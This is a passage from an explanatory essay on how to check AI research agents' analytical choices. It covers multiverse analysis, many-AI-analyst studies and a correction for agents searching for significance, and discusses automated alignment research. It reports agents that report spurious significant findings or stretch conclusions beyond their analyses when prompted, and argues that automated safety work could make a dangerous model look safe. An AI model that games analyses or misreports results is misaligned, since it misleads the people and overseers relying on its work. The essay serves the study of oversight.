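For decision i, let dᵢ be the score of the agent's choice minus the score of the rejected option, and let s be the standard deviation of these 50 differences. Then:

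average advantage = (1/50) × Σ dᵢ

standard error = s / √50

If the average is 2.0 points and s is 6.0, the standard error is 0.85 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7, so the agent's choices are probably better than the options it rejects.

A random pick from all five options would match the agent's choice one time in five, so the agent's advantage over a random pick is four fifths of 2.0, or 1.6 points.

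Comparing the agent with the default takes extra runs. Suppose the agent chose the default in 20 decisions, and the random draw included it in 8 of the other 30. The team then needs another 22 runs to score the default in every decision. The table adds an invented result for this comparison.

| Agent's choice compared with | Average advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn rejected option | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
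| A random pick from all five | 1.6 | 0.3 to 2.9 |
| The default | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |

On these figures, the agent chooses better than chance, but the team has no good evidence that it chooses better than someone who always uses the default.

The calculation treats the 50 decisions as independent. If they came from five projects with ten decisions each, one good or bad assumption could affect all ten decisions in a project. In that case, the team should average the differences within each project and compute the standard error from the five averages, which usually gives a much wider interval.

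### What the sample reveals about the oracle

Suppose that the rejected option beat the agent's choice in 15 of the 50 comparisons. Because the draws were random, the team can estimate that 30% of all the rejected options were better than the agent's choice. Each decision had four rejected options, so an average of 1.2 were better, and the agent's choice ranked about 2.2 out of five on average. A random pick would rank third on average.

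The sample can't show how often the agent picked the best option. The better options could all belong to 30% of the decisions, which would mean the agent picked the best option in the other 70%. But if every decision had at least one better option, the agent never picked the best.

The sample does limit how far the agent could be from the oracle. If we count the rejected option's lead over the agent's choice as zero whenever the rejected option lost, its average lead was 15 × 4 / 50, or 1.2 points. The largest of four such leads is at least their average and at most their sum, so the oracle's average lead must be between 1.2 and 4.8 points. The agent beat the default by 0.3 points, so it closed between 6% and 20% of the gap between the default and the oracle, before allowing for sampling error.

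To narrow this range, the team could pick ten decisions at random and run the three remaining options in each, for another 30 runs. It should also repeat some runs with new random seeds. Luck tends to cancel out in the average advantage, but it inflates the estimate of the oracle's lead, which counts only cases where a rejected option won. More runs won't show how good the unlisted options were.

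### Running every defensible analysis

An AI agent that analyses data chooses measures, exclusions and statistical tests, and these choices usually can't be scored against held-out data. A reviewer can check them by running every analysis that a careful researcher could defend and seeing whether the conclusion holds. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis.

The team in the deception example could count false claims as a share of all answers or only of answers that make a claim. If it also has three reasonable rules for ambiguous answers and two for weighting the prompts, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 defensible analyses. Treating 3,000 answers from three trained copies as 3,000 separate trials is a mistake, so it does not belong on the list.

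In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) built a system of agents that does this for published papers. One agent lists the choices that were open to the original researchers. A second rejects the invalid ones and sets the statistical test before any estimates are produced. A third runs the combinations of the remaining choices. A fourth reviews the code, and it caught some serious errors, including a placebo test (a search for an effect where there should be none) that the real effect had contaminated.

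A test of the system on ten studies from a management journal included 1,755 analyses. The system reproduced every original estimate, but many conclusions depended on particular analytical choices. In one paper, the effect had the published direction in all 216 analyses but was statistically significant in only 30%. In another, only 22% of the analyses had the published direction, and none supported the conclusion. The median cost per paper was $56, for about three hours of agent time.

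Gao and Xiao warn against accepting these results automatically, because researchers can reasonably disagree about which analyses are valid. In three papers, the validating agent rejected the authors' own main choice.

The share of analyses that support a conclusion is also easy to misread. In a statistics blog post, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica (2026) objects that the analyses are not a random sample of anything. If five of the deception team's 12 analyses give a significant result, that does not mean the effect has a 42% chance of being real. Adding six near-copies of one analysis would change the share without adding any evidence. The team learns more by finding out which choice overturns the conclusion and whether there is a good reason to prefer one option.

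A conclusion can have a basic problem even when a high share of analyses support it. In one of Gao and Xiao's papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but only one of the 91 also passed a placebo test.

The list of analyses can be incomplete too. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) found that about a third of the choices recovered from one set of AI analysts' work did not fit a fixed list of categories, and that in one case an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

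### Giving many AI analysts the same data

Human analysts often reach different conclusions from the same data. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Several groups have repeated such experiments with AI analysts, which lets them change the instructions and observe the effect.

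*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the referee data. The study used four models and five prompted personas, ranging from a sceptic of the hypothesis to an analyst encouraged to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two personas, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

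An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them, including 57% of those with the persona that sought confirmation most strongly. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. Each approved analysis could be defensible on its own, so an auditor that reads one analysis at a time can't tell whether someone ran 20 analyses and reported the best. Anyone relying on an agent's analysis should ask for the prompts and the number of runs as well as the code.

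An AI's conclusion can also fail to match its analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, two of the 20 Claude Code runs concluded that it does. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, 18 reached that conclusion.

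Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, with the average share that were significant in the predicted direction rising only from 19% to 26%. The main change was that fewer runs committed to a rule for interpreting the estimates. Ten neutral runs quoted a rule from their own plan in their conclusions, compared with two under the new prompt. The number of supportive Codex runs changed much less, from three to five. Setting a written rule in advance for which results count as support would have exposed the problem with Claude Code, while running more analyses would not have.

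Agreement among AI analysts is weak evidence that they are right. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses to test. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Written reviews from other agents led 42% to change a measure, but the estimates remained about as spread out as before.

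The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and many switched again. Among agents measuring trading volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute these changes to imitation because the agents gave no analytical reason for them.

The agents also shared some preferences. All 150 fitted a trend line by the same standard method, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had chosen for a similar task. The instructions may have encouraged this. *AI "Errors"* (2026), which compares AI models with 164 human teams, reports a similarly narrow set of analyses. On complex tasks, the AI estimates were also consistently shifted away from the human ones. But Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex's methods were about as varied as those of human teams, and Claude Code's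 were more varied. Agents therefore don't always use a narrow range of methods, but a user can't rule out a narrow range by counting how many agents agree.

### Correcting for a search for significance

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Researchers often call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which should happen about 5% of the time when there is no effect. This rate no longer holds if the analyst looks at several results before deciding which to report.

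In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Some agents tried to correct for testing several hypotheses, but this did not solve the problem because the data had also influenced which hypotheses they counted.

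Their remedy uses the fact that a user can reset an agent and run it again, which is impossible with a human analyst. After the agent has reported an analysis, the user gives fresh copies of it random portions of the data. The user also runs the reported analysis on each portion and notes where its p-value is at least as low as the original. The correction depends on a ratio, λ:

λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks that favourable) / (how often the agent picks it overall)

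By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the original. If the agent picks the same analysis on 60% of the favourable portions but only 30% of all portions, λ is 2, so a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. If the agent picks the same analysis whatever the data look like, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. On real data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6 Luna tried to limit its search but still picked an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. With data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

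The method requires many extra runs. It assumes that the user wrote the prompt before seeing any results and that the analysis would have been valid if the agent had planned it in advance. If an agent always makes the same mistake, λ will be 1 and the mistake will remain.

### When nobody can measure the result

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research could make a dangerous system look safe even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with the overall judgment that a laboratory makes before it releases a new model. Their argument has four steps:

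1. This judgment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. One is deciding what a test of honesty on a weak model implies about a stronger one.
2. Developers train agents partly on human approval. On such tasks this teaches agents to produce work that looks right, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
3. Reviewers may find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment is for. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and might eventually rely on arguments that nobody can follow.
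4. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. A laboratory that wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

A reviewer who reads papers one at a time may also miss an assumption they share. Suppose ten papers indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If the errors would all come from one false assumption that the papers share, the chance is 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

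The argument doesn't show how common such errors are, and human research has them too. Much depends on whether people's mistakes about alignment are mostly random or mostly systematic. Having more people check the work makes random mistakes matter less, but it doesn't remove systematic ones if the reviewers are similar.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, a reader can check the equations or find out who wrote it and how. People rely on both kinds of evidence when they assess a colleague's research, because they usually have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence about the process behind an AI system's work, so they need to be better at checking its output.

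Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate experimental alignment research fairly well, as they do in other sciences. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because often people can check it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to interpret what it sees and how to present it, and these decisions affect the larger judgment about safety.

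The 100-run check provides evidence about the process. A good record on 50 measured decisions is a reason to trust the agent's next decision of the same kind, even if nobody measures it. The record is much weaker evidence about decisions of a different kind, such as judging whether a measure captures honesty at all.

### Expert panels

A panel of experts can correct individual mistakes. If five reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging a design correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each reviewer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

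Structured methods can make a panel more careful. In the Delphi method, experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Discussion made TASTE's confident raters agree more often, but agreement does not prove they were right. Bowkis and colleagues think better panels would help but probably not enough, because a panel is still limited by what people can judge.

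### Critique by other models

Models are useful for finding familiar kinds of errors, such as data leakage or a faulty statistical test. A team can ask a model for the most serious flaw in a design instead of a general opinion, and show it competing designs in both orders to detect position bias.

Critics may still miss errors they share with the agent that did the work. Using models from several companies reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. When Gao and Xiao repeated their stock market test with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. For several other hypotheses, though, the OpenAI agents disagreed among themselves over the same choices as the Claude agents did.

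Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges the point that decides the dispute. This could work well when one false step would invalidate the whole argument. Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety assessment is seldom like this. It combines many uncertain results that depend on one another, and current debate methods don't specify how to combine the separate judgments into an overall one.

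### Practice problems with known answers

A team can test its checkers on problems whose answers it already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, and research that people completed after the model's training data ended. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tries to find them.

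These tests measure the whole checking process, including the people in it, but even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Reviewers who find all 30 planted errors could still be missing nearly 10% of errors in general, because reviewers who miss one error in ten would find all 30 about 4% of the time. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Problems with known answers are also ones that somebody was able to solve, so success on them may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer yet.

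### Completing safety papers

A related test is to hide most of a safety paper's experiments and have models propose them. One developer did this with four recent papers, showing seven models only the main finding and letting each make up to 64 proposals. A judge model then counted how many of the hidden experiments the proposals matched. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed all involved the same training technique, which the main finding gave little reason to consider.

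The test can show whether an agent thinks of the controls a careful researcher would want. But with 64 proposals and no ranking, it measures how well the agent comes up with options much more than how well it chooses among them. Fewer proposals would make the choice matter more. The test also gives no credit for a good experiment that the authors didn't think of, and several of the unmatched proposals looked reasonable to the developer.

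The developer and a commenter agreed that memory of the four papers does not explain these results, but models trained later may have seen the papers. Using unpublished papers, like those in the Princeton study, would avoid this problem, though the test could still reward an agent for repeating the authors' oversights.

### Errors that people and models share

Language models learn from what people have written, and developers adjust them using people's judgments, so they can inherit a field's mistaken assumptions. In the deception example, suppose almost everyone wrongly believes that a model that is honest in tests will be honest elsewhere. The agent may then choose an experiment that depends on this belief. The expert panel may approve it, a critic model may find no fault, and the hidden experiments in a completion test may depend on the same belief.

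Bowkis and colleagues compare this with the ether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have approved an experiment that assumed the ether existed. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could safely be wrong about the ether for decades, but a laboratory that is wrong about a powerful model's honesty may not get the chance to correct its mistake.
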